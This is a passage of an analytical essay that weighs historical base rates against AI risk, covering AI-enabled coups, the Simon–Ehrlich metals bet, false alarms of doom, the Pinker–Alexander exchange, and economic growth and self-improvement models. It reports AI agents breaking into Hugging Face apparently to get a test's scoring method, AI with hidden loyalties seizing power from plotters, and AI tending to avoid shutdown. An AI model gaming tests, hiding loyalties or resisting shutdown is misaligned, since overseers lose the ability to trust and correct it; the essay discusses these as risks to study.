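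This argument is a better challenge to the base rate than the bare claim that AI is unprecedented, because it includes a cause for the old pattern, a way that cause could disappear, and signs that anyone can watch for. Forecasters could track how much of an army can fight without human soldiers, how many people must approve its orders, and whether its AI comes from several suppliers. They could also track whether outside auditors may search AI models for hidden loyalties, and who has access to the strongest models. If robots remain a small part of most armies and each still needs an order from a junior officer, the old record will remain a fair guide to military coups. Davidson and colleagues call the risk "alarmingly high" but don't put a number on it.

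### Could AI make coups harder?

AI might instead strengthen the checks on rulers. A robot trained to put the law first might refuse every illegal order, including those a frightened conscript might obey. Legislators and courts could also use AI to examine far more of what a government does.

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to train their systems this way, but they doubt it will happen without a deliberate effort, because leaders will press for obedience and the law is often unclear in a crisis. If a president and a court each claim that the other is acting illegally, an instruction to follow the law doesn't settle whom a robot should obey. And thousands of robots running the same model might all make the same mistake, while soldiers would make different ones.

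The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026 suggests that developers can't yet make AI reliably law-abiding. They also can't make it reliably obedient, which a plotter would need. Davidson and colleagues think that a coup using AI with hidden aims of its own might succeed at first, but that the AI might then take power from the plotters.

Armed forces may also adopt AI slowly, as large organisations often do with new technology. Human operators are responsible for checking that current military systems are used legally. Davidson and colleagues reply that a war or an arms race could lead to rushed decisions, which is plausible. Their scenario of a secretly built robot army doesn't require military adoption, but it assumes that AI can already run whole factories without people. The prospect of slow adoption is a strong objection to predictions of a robot coup in the next few years.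 It is a weaker reason for long-term confidence, though slow adoption would give governments more time to notice the warning signs.

Several competing companies and governments might also have equally good AI. Davidson and colleagues agree that the danger is much greater if one project is far ahead. In the AISI tests described earlier, freely downloadable models were only months behind the leaders, which is evidence against such a lead. A large lead could still appear quickly if one company were the first to have AI do most of its AI research.

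Buying robots from three competing suppliers makes an army less vulnerable to a hidden loyalty planted by one of them, but it offers little protection from a president if all three have openly built their robots to obey him. Developers restrict access to AI models' most dangerous hacking abilities to prevent crime, but the fewer people who have these abilities, the greater their advantage over everyone else. Davidson and colleagues would therefore share restricted abilities with auditors and with legislators from several parties.

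### Whether such a regime would last

History also gives some reason to expect that a seizure of power would not lead to permanent dictatorship. In Przeworski and Limongi's data, a dictatorship had about a 2% chance of ending in any year, which implies an expected life of nearly fifty years. The most extreme regimes have not stayed extreme even that long. Nazi Germany lasted twelve years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less repressive after Stalin and Mao died.

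In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether the causes of these changes would persist. He argued that popular revolt had rarely posed much danger to totalitarian regimes, and that they changed when a dictator died and his successors no longer believed in the system, partly because they could see that freer countries were doing better.

Caplan thought that better surveillance of the public would do little to prolong such regimes, which already kept order by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He thought officials who hid their doubts were a greater threat to a regime's survival. Technology that exposed those officials, or that kept a dictator alive far longer, could make a regime outlast any in the historical record. AI might help identify officials with doubts by analysing every official's messages and behaviour. It might also make officials unnecessary.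 Davidson and colleagues warn that a ruler could replace even his closest allies with loyal AI systems and leave those systems to pursue his goals far into the future. A successor with doubts would then have no chance to change course.

Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25% if only one country remained. By his reasoning, an AI-run dictatorship in one country would still be vulnerable to the example and pressure of freer ones. It could escape that pressure if its lead in AI let it dominate the rest of the world. Davidson and colleagues consider such dominance possible if the coup takes place in the leading AI power.

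## Failed predictions of disaster, from the Simon–Ehrlich bet to AI

Sceptics also cite the record of earlier warnings. People have often predicted that technology or population growth would ruin civilisation, and so far it has survived. The best-known test of such a prediction was a bet about the price of metals.

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He thought a growing population would make resources scarcer and much more expensive. The economist Julian Simon thought the opposite, as Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy explain in an analysis for Human Progress. Simon accepted that a shortage would raise prices for a while, but he expected high prices to make people use less of a material, look for new supplies, invent substitutes and recycle, which would leave the price lower than before the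 shortage. If copper doubles in price, for example, telephone companies have a reason to develop glass-fibre cables. When copper becomes cheap again, they still have the glass fibre, so they need less copper.

Simon challenged Ehrlich to choose $1,000 worth of raw materials and a period of more than a year. If the basket cost more at the end, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte, chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the parties signed the contract in October 1980. Ten years later the real price of the basket had fallen by 36%, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. (The two figures fit together if the cheque was in 1990 dollars. Consumer prices had risen by about 58%, so $1,000 in 1980 was worth about $1,580 in 1990, and 36% of that is about $570.)

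### Would Simon have won in other decades?

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, repeated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007, putting equal money into each of the five metals at the start. Ehrlich would have won most of these bets, and 59% of bets lasting 25 years. The decade he bet on was one of his 15 worst. Pooley and Tupy then extended the data to 2019, changed two of the rules, and found that Simon would have won most of the time.

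| Method | Ten-year bets | Won by Ehrlich | Won by Simon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues: adjusted for consumer prices, 1900–2007 | 98 | 61.2% | 38.8% |
| Pooley and Tupy: adjusted for hourly pay, 1900–2019 | 110 | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| The same, leaving out war years | 73 | 30.1% | 69.9% |

Pooley and Tupy divided the price of the metals by the hourly pay of blue-collar workers, which gives the hours of work needed to buy the basket. This favours Simon because pay has mostly risen faster than consumer prices. Suppose that over ten years, after inflation, the basket's price rises 10% and pay rises 15%. Ehrlich wins on the inflation-adjusted price, but Simon wins on hours of work, because the basket takes about 4% fewer hours to buy. The actual bet adjusted for inflation, so Kiel and colleagues are closer to its terms. Hours of work are a better measure of whether people can afford metals,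 but they can fall because factories have become more productive, even while ore is getting harder to find.

The other change has more support in the contract, which was void if the United States was at war on 24 September 1990. Human Progress applies this clause to the whole period, counting Korea, Vietnam and the War on Terror as wars. Judging by the percentages, Simon would have won 51 of the 73 bets that remained but only about nine of the 37 that Pooley and Tupy dropped. The exclusion therefore helps Simon a great deal, partly for reasons that have little to do with war. Metals became expensive in the 2000s, during the War on Terror, mainly because of demand from China. Someone forecasting the price of copper also can't exclude the wars of the next decade.

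These percentages are all less firm than they look, because neighbouring ten-year periods share nine of their ten years and the twentieth century had only ten separate decades. According to earlier research that Kiel and colleagues cite, Simon would have won five of those decades by large margins, as well as a single bet over the whole century. This is compatible with Kiel and colleagues' finding that Ehrlich would have made an average return of 10.5% on his ten-year bets, because average returns can be positive even when prices don't rise overall. If a price doubles in one period and halves in the next, the returns of +100% and −50% average +25%, even though the price ends where it began.

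The choice of metals also matters. If equal money goes into five metals and one triples in price while the other four fall by 40%, the basket gains 8%. An international cartel had propped up the price of tin for years, and the cartel's collapse in 1985 helped Simon even though it had nothing to do with how much tin was left in the ground.

A ten-year bet on five metals is therefore a poor test of either man's theory. Simon's case is stronger over the long run, because the amount of work needed to buy the five metals fell by 87% between 1900 and 2019 while world population grew nearly fivefold. Ehrlich's prediction of mass starvation in the 1970s failed much more clearly than his choice of metals.

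### Harms without a price

Simon's argument works when somebody has to pay more as the problem gets worse. A factory that dumps waste in a river pays nothing extra as the fish die, so nobody has a reason to stop because of the price of its goods. People have to notice the damage and then ban the dumping, tax it or sue. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer were useful and would have stayed cheap however thin the layer became. Governments agreed to restrict them in 1987 because scientists had measured the damage.

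Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a second bet on 15 trends, including global temperature and cropland per person. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. His objection was reasonable, since people can live longer and better while some of these trends worsen. But a measure of present welfare can miss damage whose main effects come later.

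The dangers people attribute to AI are more like the polluted river than the copper shortage. A company that releases an unsafe model collects the revenue, while much of the harm may fall on people who aren't its customers. Courts could make the company pay for the damage from a hacked hospital, but it couldn't cover a disaster that cost more than everything it owned. Falling metal prices are therefore little evidence that markets will correct dangers of this kind.

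### The case from false alarms

In a chapter of *Enlightenment Now* (2018) on existential threats, Pinker argues that people are too ready to believe in technological doom and that false alarms are harmful. They use up limited money and attention, and people who expect the world to end may stop trying to improve it. One of his examples is the "millennium bug", the fear that computers would fail in 2000 because many of them stored only the last two digits of the year. He still treats nuclear war and climate change as serious problems. On AI, he argues that the pessimists confuse intelligence with a desire for power. He also finds it hard to believe that engineers who could build a superhuman machine would be foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it.

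Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an essay from April 2026, argues more broadly. It lists nuclear war, pollution, exhausted resources, overpopulation and global warming as popular predictions of the end of civilisation, with AI the latest. Such predictions are fairly recent. Hardly anyone made them during the Industrial Revolution. In the nineteenth century, the fear that coal would run out worried intellectuals but not the public. Just after the First World War, commentators across the West began to warn that new weapons would destroy civilisation. The war had killed about as large a share of people as the Napoleonic Wars, but it shocked those who had believed that humanity was past such things. The essay suggests that these beliefs spread in a common pattern, whether or not a particular one is plausible.

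That is a good reason not to treat the popularity of a fear as evidence for it. It doesn't refute the arguments behind the fear, and Palladium accepts that people should evaluate each prediction's reasoning separately. The fears of the 1920s were also partly right. Weapons became far more destructive, and some writers foresaw the bombing of cities, although they overestimated how much it would achieve.

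The list also mixes predictions that failed with predictions that haven't been tested. The mass starvation predicted for the 1970s did not happen. Warnings about nuclear war were mostly about what would happen if one broke out, and none has. Predictions about global warming and AI are still unresolved. Because the list is restricted to predictions that civilisation would end, it can't include any that came true. It leaves out correct warnings of smaller disasters, such as epidemiologists' warnings of a pandemic in the years before Covid-19 and engineers' warnings about New Orleans's flood defences before Hurricane Katrina.

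Some predictions fail because people act on them, as may have happened with Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons. But anyone whose prediction fails can claim to have prevented the disaster. Comparisons can sometimes show whether the claim is true. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on Y2K computer repairs, yet countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious problems, so much of the spending was probably unnecessary. The evidence that action prevented harm is stronger for ozone, because the chemicals that damage it kept building up in the air until governments restricted them, and then declined.

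Émile Torres, who studies existential risk and then wrote as Phil Torres, traced quotations in the chapter to their sources and argued that Pinker had taken some out of context. In a 2019 article for Salon, Torres urged readers to look for other errors in the book. Pinker replied in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019) that the alleged errors were mainly about quotations. If so, they hardly affect the record of failed predictions, but they matter more where Pinker relies on experts' opinions. For example, he listed the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the experts who doubted the danger from AI, although Russell had been warning about it for several years.

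Track records are also a problem for predictions of human extinction, because nobody could look back on a correct one. Whenever someone compiles a list of these predictions, all those that have fallen due will be wrong. Our survival is still evidence of a lower risk, for the reason Thomas gave in his reply to the anthropic shadow. If humanity had faced 20 dangers that each had a 10% chance of killing everyone, it would have had only a 12% chance of surviving them all. But as with nuclear war, survival does little to help us tell a small risk from a much smaller one.

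### What a new warning inherits from old ones

A record of false alarms should lower the starting probability for a new alarm, which its own evidence can then raise. In terms of odds,

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't.

Suppose there have been 20 comparable warnings of catastrophe and all were wrong. Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 22 chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 21. Engineers then test the new technology and get a result that is ten times as likely if the danger is real than if it is not. The odds become 10 to 21, a probability of 32%. The probability would have been 9% after 100 false alarms and 91% after none. Past false alarms can therefore lower the estimate a lot, but a 32% chance of catastrophe is still too high to dismiss.

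The result depends on which warnings belong on the list. If 15 of the 20 were about wars that never broke out or dates that haven't arrived, only five have failed. The starting odds are then 1 to 6, and the same test result raises the probability to 63%. This is reference class tennis again, because choosing a different list can double the probability without anyone disputing a fact about the technology.

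The likelihood ratio is just as easy to get wrong. Many of the false alarms also came with vivid stories, worried experts and alarming magazine covers, so these should barely change the odds. A ratio as high as ten requires evidence of a kind that most false alarms lacked. For AI, the best candidates are experiments and incidents in which systems did some of what the pessimists had predicted.

Even a small probability of disaster can justify a precaution. If a precaution would halve the chance of a disaster a thousand times as harmful as the precaution itself, it is worth taking whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 0.2%. Pinker's point about the harm of false alarms is a fair answer when the precaution would do a lot of harm. Halting all AI research could delay new medicines, for instance, while testing a model before release would do much less harm, so the same probability of disaster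 might justify testing models but not halting research.

### Pinker and Alexander on AI

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued with Pinker about these questions in public in the autumn of 2026. Alexander had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, AI systems kill almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. On 20 September, annoyed by Pinker's posts on social media, he challenged Pinker to a public debate.

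In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined. He described formal debates as a spectator sport that rewards clever insults, and suggested betting on verifiable predictions instead of an audience's vote. He apologised for any offence but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that turns human bodies into raw material for paperclips.

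Two of his arguments are about the nature of intelligence. He objects to treating it as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He also thinks the paperclip story confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate and assumes that an AI would pursue one goal and ignore everything else, according to a Chinese news report on the letter, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*.

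Neither argument relies on past trends, but Alexander's reply does. He writes that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been better than the last, so GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will surpass people. He expects progress to level off eventually but sees no good reason to think it will do so just below the human level. He compares Pinker's objection to a 2017 spoof paper that "proves" machines can never be larger than people because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

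Alexander also reviews Pinker's forecasting record, starting with doubts Pinker expressed in 2019. In 2022 the two men took part in a long argument about whether larger language models would stop making the mistakes of smaller ones, such as failing to add one trophy to two. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, recalls that Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. Pinker guessed that such failures would persist, but GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

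IT之家 reports that Pinker now admits he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't foresee how recklessly AI companies would release their products. If failed predictions of doom are a reason to doubt new ones, then failed predictions about the limits of AI should be a reason to doubt new predictions of that kind too. His admission about the companies bears directly on whether a more capable AI would be dangerous, though his underestimate of language models does not. In *Enlightenment Now*, he found it reassuring that nobody would hand control to a machine without testing it first, which assumes that developers are careful.

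The evidence that intelligence is a single ability is good but incomplete. Alexander cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. This strongly supports calling one model more intelligent than another. However, the models mostly learned from similar data, and the larger ones had more of every resource, so their skills might rise together even if intelligence were many separate abilities. Skills that depend on practical experience may also lag behind. In the biology trial described earlier, AI models gave beginners little detectable help in the laboratory, although models had already matched virologists on a written test.

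That result fits Pinker's claim that knowledge of the world has to come from experiments. Alexander also mentions an OpenAI model's recent work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The work is striking progress, but it doesn't test Pinker's claim, because mathematics doesn't require experiments. The need for experiments may slow AI down without preventing it from developing dangerous abilities, since an AI could direct experiments or read the results of other people's.

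An AI could do great harm without desiring power, even though Pinker is probably right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring that desire. The Hugging Face agents, for example, seem to have been trying to get a test's scoring method. Almost any goal can give a system some reason to gain access, gather resources or avoid being switched off. Neither the trend in capabilities nor the record of false alarms shows how strong that tendency will be in future systems, or whether developers can train it away. Alexander's estimate leaves at least a two-in-three chance that AI won't kill everyone, so he evidently doesn't think greater intelligence is enough to cause extinction.

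Pinker and Alexander disagree less about the nearer dangers than their tone suggests, though Alexander's letter calls Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously. IT之家 reports that he wants careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control, while Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. They disagree most about whether these dangers could escalate enough to end humanity, and so about how much progress is worth giving up to prevent that.

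Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a longer reply published on 23 November, returns to the record of failed predictions by pointing out that 2027 was only about six weeks away. *AI 2027* had given 2027 as the single most likely year for AI to overtake people, though the median estimates behind it were somewhat later. Even in its scenario, the killing comes three years after that, so people being alive at the end of 2027 will not count as a failed prediction of extinction. But if AI systems still can't do most of the work of AI researchers by then, the forecast of rapid progress will have missed its most likely date.

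A bet like Simon's could settle the forecast about capabilities, but a pessimist who bet on extinction and was right could not collect afterwards. Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided this problem in 2017 by having Caplan pay in advance. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

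## Steady economic growth as evidence about AI

Much of the disagreement about AI is over its pace. If AI changes the economy over fifty years, courts will have time to decide who pays for its mistakes, companies can replace old software, and armies can test small numbers of robots before relying on them. If the same changes take three years, most of this work will be unfinished when people need it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) add in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a sudden jump in capabilities would leave less time to build safeguards and could give political elites a temporary surge of power.

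People who expect slow change can point to a long record of steady growth. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) puts the average growth of US income per person since 1820 at 1.7% a year. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) describes growth in the leading economies as constant for 150 years. Economists often round the rate to 2%, at which income doubles every 35 years and rises almost twentyfold in 150. During that time Americans adopted electricity, cars, computers and the internet, and none of them obviously changed the long-run rate.

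A forecaster who ignored the excitement about each new technology and predicted 2% growth would have done well. New technologies may even be the reason growth has been so steady, if each one starts to add to growth as the gains from the last one run out. In that case, AI would keep growth at 2% for a few more decades, when growth would otherwise have slowed.

The weak point of this argument is that nobody has a good explanation for why growth has been so steady. Roodman notes that standard growth models produce constant growth only when economists build it into the assumptions. Population growth does not seem to explain it, since in the United States it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per person kept growing at about the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors takes an ever-larger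 research effort. The 2% growth rate may therefore have depended on a growing supply of researchers, which AI could change.

### Growth that speeds up

Over thousands of years, growth in world output has accelerated rather than stayed steady. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while humanity's earliest doublings may have taken millennia. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divided two million years of output into three growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. Each mode raised output a few hundredfold and grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. If a new mode brought the same speed-up, world output would double in about ten weeks instead of 19 years. Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly" suggests such a mode might appear within a century. The caution is right, because three modes provide only two transitions to learn from.

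Roodman used a single equation instead of separate modes:

g = s × y^B

Here g is the growth rate of output, y is its level and s sets the overall pace. If B is zero, growth is constant. If B is positive, the economy grows faster as it gets larger. Roodman's preferred estimate of B, from data going back to 10,000 BCE, is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46% and the next doubling takes about a third less time. Output last doubled over the 19 years up to 2019, so the next doubling would take 13 years and the one after that nine, and infinitely many would fit into about 41 years. Roodman's full model adds random shocks and bases its pace on the whole record instead of the last two decades. Its median date for infinite output is 2047.

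Infinite output is impossible, and Roodman doesn't expect it. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the past two centuries suggest. Growth could speed up greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or the economy could collapse if it destroys something it depends on. His model also puts the chance that growth never explodes at about 10⁻⁶⁹. Like Grilo's smallest estimates of extinction risk, that number doesn't include the chance that the model is wrong.

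The long and short records give opposite forecasts because they imply different values of B. US income per person rose about 29-fold in the two centuries after 1820. If B had been 0.55 throughout, the growth rate would have risen more than sixfold. It hardly changed, so fitting the equation to those two centuries gives a B close to zero.

There is also evidence that B is negative. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found that total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain, tends to rise by equal amounts instead of equal percentages, which corresponds to a B of −1. If productivity gains two units a year, it grows by 2% when it stands at 100 and by 1% when it reaches 200.

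The table starts from 2% growth and extends each pattern.

| Record | B | Growth after one doubling | Growth after three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity (Jones and colleagues) | −1 | 1% | 0.25% |
| US income per person since 1820 | about 0 | 2% | 2% |
| World output since 10,000 BCE (Roodman) | 0.55 | 2.9% | 6.3% |

Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found breaks even in the additive pattern, with yearly gains becoming larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. A forecaster who accepts this account should expect percentage growth to decline but still allow for another jump in the yearly gains.

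### The forecast for 13 November 2026

The accelerating equation has already failed one public test. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve matched the estimates to within about 7% and reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The researchers thought they could predict the date to within about ten years, because they were extending the record by only 4%. (Von Foerster did not take the infinity literally. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) explains that he used the equation to draw attention to population growth.)

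The curve predicted population well for about three decades. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that population began to fall below it around 1993, partly because birth rates had dropped. The formula gives about 27 billion people for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. Nobody could have foreseen this from the curve's good fit over two thousand years, but anyone who studied family sizes in the 1970s could have seen the reason. A commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's plain-language account of his own model, thinks models of early growth naturally fail in this way.

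Davidson uses the same change in family size to explain why growth stopped accelerating. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he argues that new ideas become harder to find, so steady growth needs a steadily growing population to look for them. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Once richer people stopped having more children, this loop broke and growth levelled off.

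AI could restore the loop if companies can use extra output to run more AI systems that do research, much as earlier societies used it to raise more children. This explanation is the best reason to take the longer record seriously, because it accounts for why growth once accelerated, why the acceleration ended and how it could return. But the loop would return only if AI can do nearly all the work of research and production, and we can't tell from past output whether it can.

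The evidence for the old loop is also shaky. Researchers infer world output in 5000 BCE from rough population estimates and assumptions about income. These guesses are smooth, so a smooth curve will fit them well even if actual growth was uneven. Ben Garfinkel argued in a 2020 essay that the early figures are too unreliable to establish continuous acceleration, and that growth may have been fairly constant for long periods with a jump at the Industrial Revolution. If he is right, another acceleration would not be the normal course of events. But even one such jump shows that the growth rate can change a great deal.

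### Bottlenecks

Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year. At that rate, output would double in under three years and rise about 14-fold in ten. The main economic objection, developed by the economist Charles Jones, is that the tasks AI can't do will limit overall growth. If a house takes 100 days of work and AI can do the 40 days of design and paperwork instantly, the same builders can finish 67% more houses, however much better the AI becomes at design. A 14-fold increase would require machines to take over about 93 of the 100 days.

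*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, considers this objection alongside others, such as regulation. They thought few of the objections would be decisive. They considered explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but did not think the evidence justified high confidence.

Bottlenecks are a strong reason not to infer explosive growth from AI's success at a few tasks, but a weaker reason to expect 2% growth forever, because robots might eventually do the other 60 days of building. Some bottlenecks are political, and better AI may not remove them. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

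### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known argument from history for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, early users try the products, and organisations then change how they work. Different things limit the speed of each stage, so a breakthrough in methods doesn't immediately change how organisations work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their work, Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products. A model can pass a professional exam without being useful to the profession. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay describes a tool for predicting sepsis that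 did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories to give each machine its own motor and place it where it was needed. Managers and workers also had to learn new ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades for similar reasons. They cite a survey which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

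The companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that harms and benefits arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. It therefore concludes that governments and companies would have many chances to limit the harm, even if AI began to improve itself.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the website LessWrong, objects that AI can differ from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. Other critics expect AI to speed up its own adoption. A capable AI might connect itself to a company's records, learn the work and correct its own mistakes, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which reviews both positions, notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) says that 40% of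 US employees use AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier. The internet took about five years to spread as far as AI did in two.

These figures measure how many people use AI but not how much they rely on it. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve one email a week counts as a user, just as a factory with one electric lamp might have counted as electrified. The argument that AI will help install itself is more persuasive, but it applies better to software companies than to hospitals, where regulators and insurers may require trials however capable the system is.

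The essay's main weakness on catastrophic risk is that some dangers don't depend on wide adoption. No customer had deployed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example. A terrorist could use AI before hospitals had reorganised around it, and slow adoption by defenders might help him. The history of electricity is good evidence that AI won't replace most workers within a few years, but it is much weaker evidence about hacking, biological weapons or accidents inside AI companies.

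### The evidence from interest rates

In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a market version of the trend argument. (Halperin is also one of Cunningham's co-authors.) If people expect to be far richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them a higher return. People who expect to be dead have less reason to save too. Either belief should raise the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. A standard formula is

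r = ρ + δ + θg,

where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the annual chance of extinction, g is expected growth in consumption and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. With ρ at 1%, no extinction risk and θ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, while growth of 30% gives 31%.

Long-term real interest rates were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote their paper, and they concluded that markets did not expect AI to cause either explosive growth or extinction within about thirty years. They also concluded that anyone who did expect either outcome should be able to profit by betting on higher rates. Market prices are better evidence than a survey of opinions, because investors lose money when they are wrong.

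Investors may not have thought about the question, however, and those who have can't easily correct the price. Someone who bets on extinction can't collect if it happens, and a trader who expects everybody to become rich has less use for the winnings. A bet on thirty-year rates can also lose money for many years before it pays. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which would push rates down. Rates also respond to much besides AI, such as in 2023, when they rose while central banks were fighting inflation, so that rise is weak evidence about AI.

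Interest rates could stay low even if well-informed investors took fast growth seriously. Suppose the real rate will be 2% for the next thirty years, unless AI transforms the economy after year twenty and raises the rate to 20% for the last ten years. If investors are certain of the transformation, a thirty-year bond will yield about 7.7%. If they give it a 10% chance, and don't demand extra return for risk, the bond will yield only about 2.3%, because its price is an average over the possible futures. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth soon, but rates would look almost the same whether investors saw a 10% chance of it or none.

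### Rapid progress and small economic effects

AI capabilities have risen much faster than the economy. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR measured how long a task, timed by how long it takes skilled people, each model can complete half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, reached 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late that year, reached 320 minutes. This task length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR corrected its method in March, lowering the results for recent models by up to 20%, and it considers any result above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years.

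The effects on companies have been much smaller so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, similarly found modest effects in the wider economy and larger ones in experiments.

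Both sides can explain these facts. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect capabilities to advance faster than products, and products to advance faster than firms reorganise. People who expect rapid change can reply that productivity gains from electricity also took decades to appear, and that AI is spreading faster. The survey is poor evidence against people who expect rapid change, since both accounts allow for a delay of some years. It does count against the prediction that the models of 2023 to 2025 would transform most firms at once.

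### When AI improves AI

An acceleration would probably begin inside AI companies, whose models already help to build their successors. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would become strong enough for progress to speed up by itself, without more researchers or computing power. They multiply the strengths of three links in the loop:

1. **Research effort to algorithms.** Algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability, has roughly tripled each year. The amount of research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so they set this link at 1.
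2. **Algorithms to capabilities.** Across past models, a 1% gain in efficiency goes with about 0.065 points on the Epoch index, which gives a strength of 6.5.
3. **Capabilities to research effort.** This is how much one extra index point adds to the effective research effort, and almost nobody has measured it.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1, which requires an extra index point to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7 on the index, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's researchers about 15% more productive.

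The actual figure seems to have been lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared when coding agents were new and their benefit was unclear. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which makes the product of the three links about 0.56. Feedback would then make growth from outside inputs about 2.3 times as fast, but progress would not keep accelerating without those inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the feedback weaker.

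But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful to researchers. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those raised productivity by about 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and using a different one in their formula can reverse the result:

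| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Required gain in research productivity per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold (the estimate they use) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

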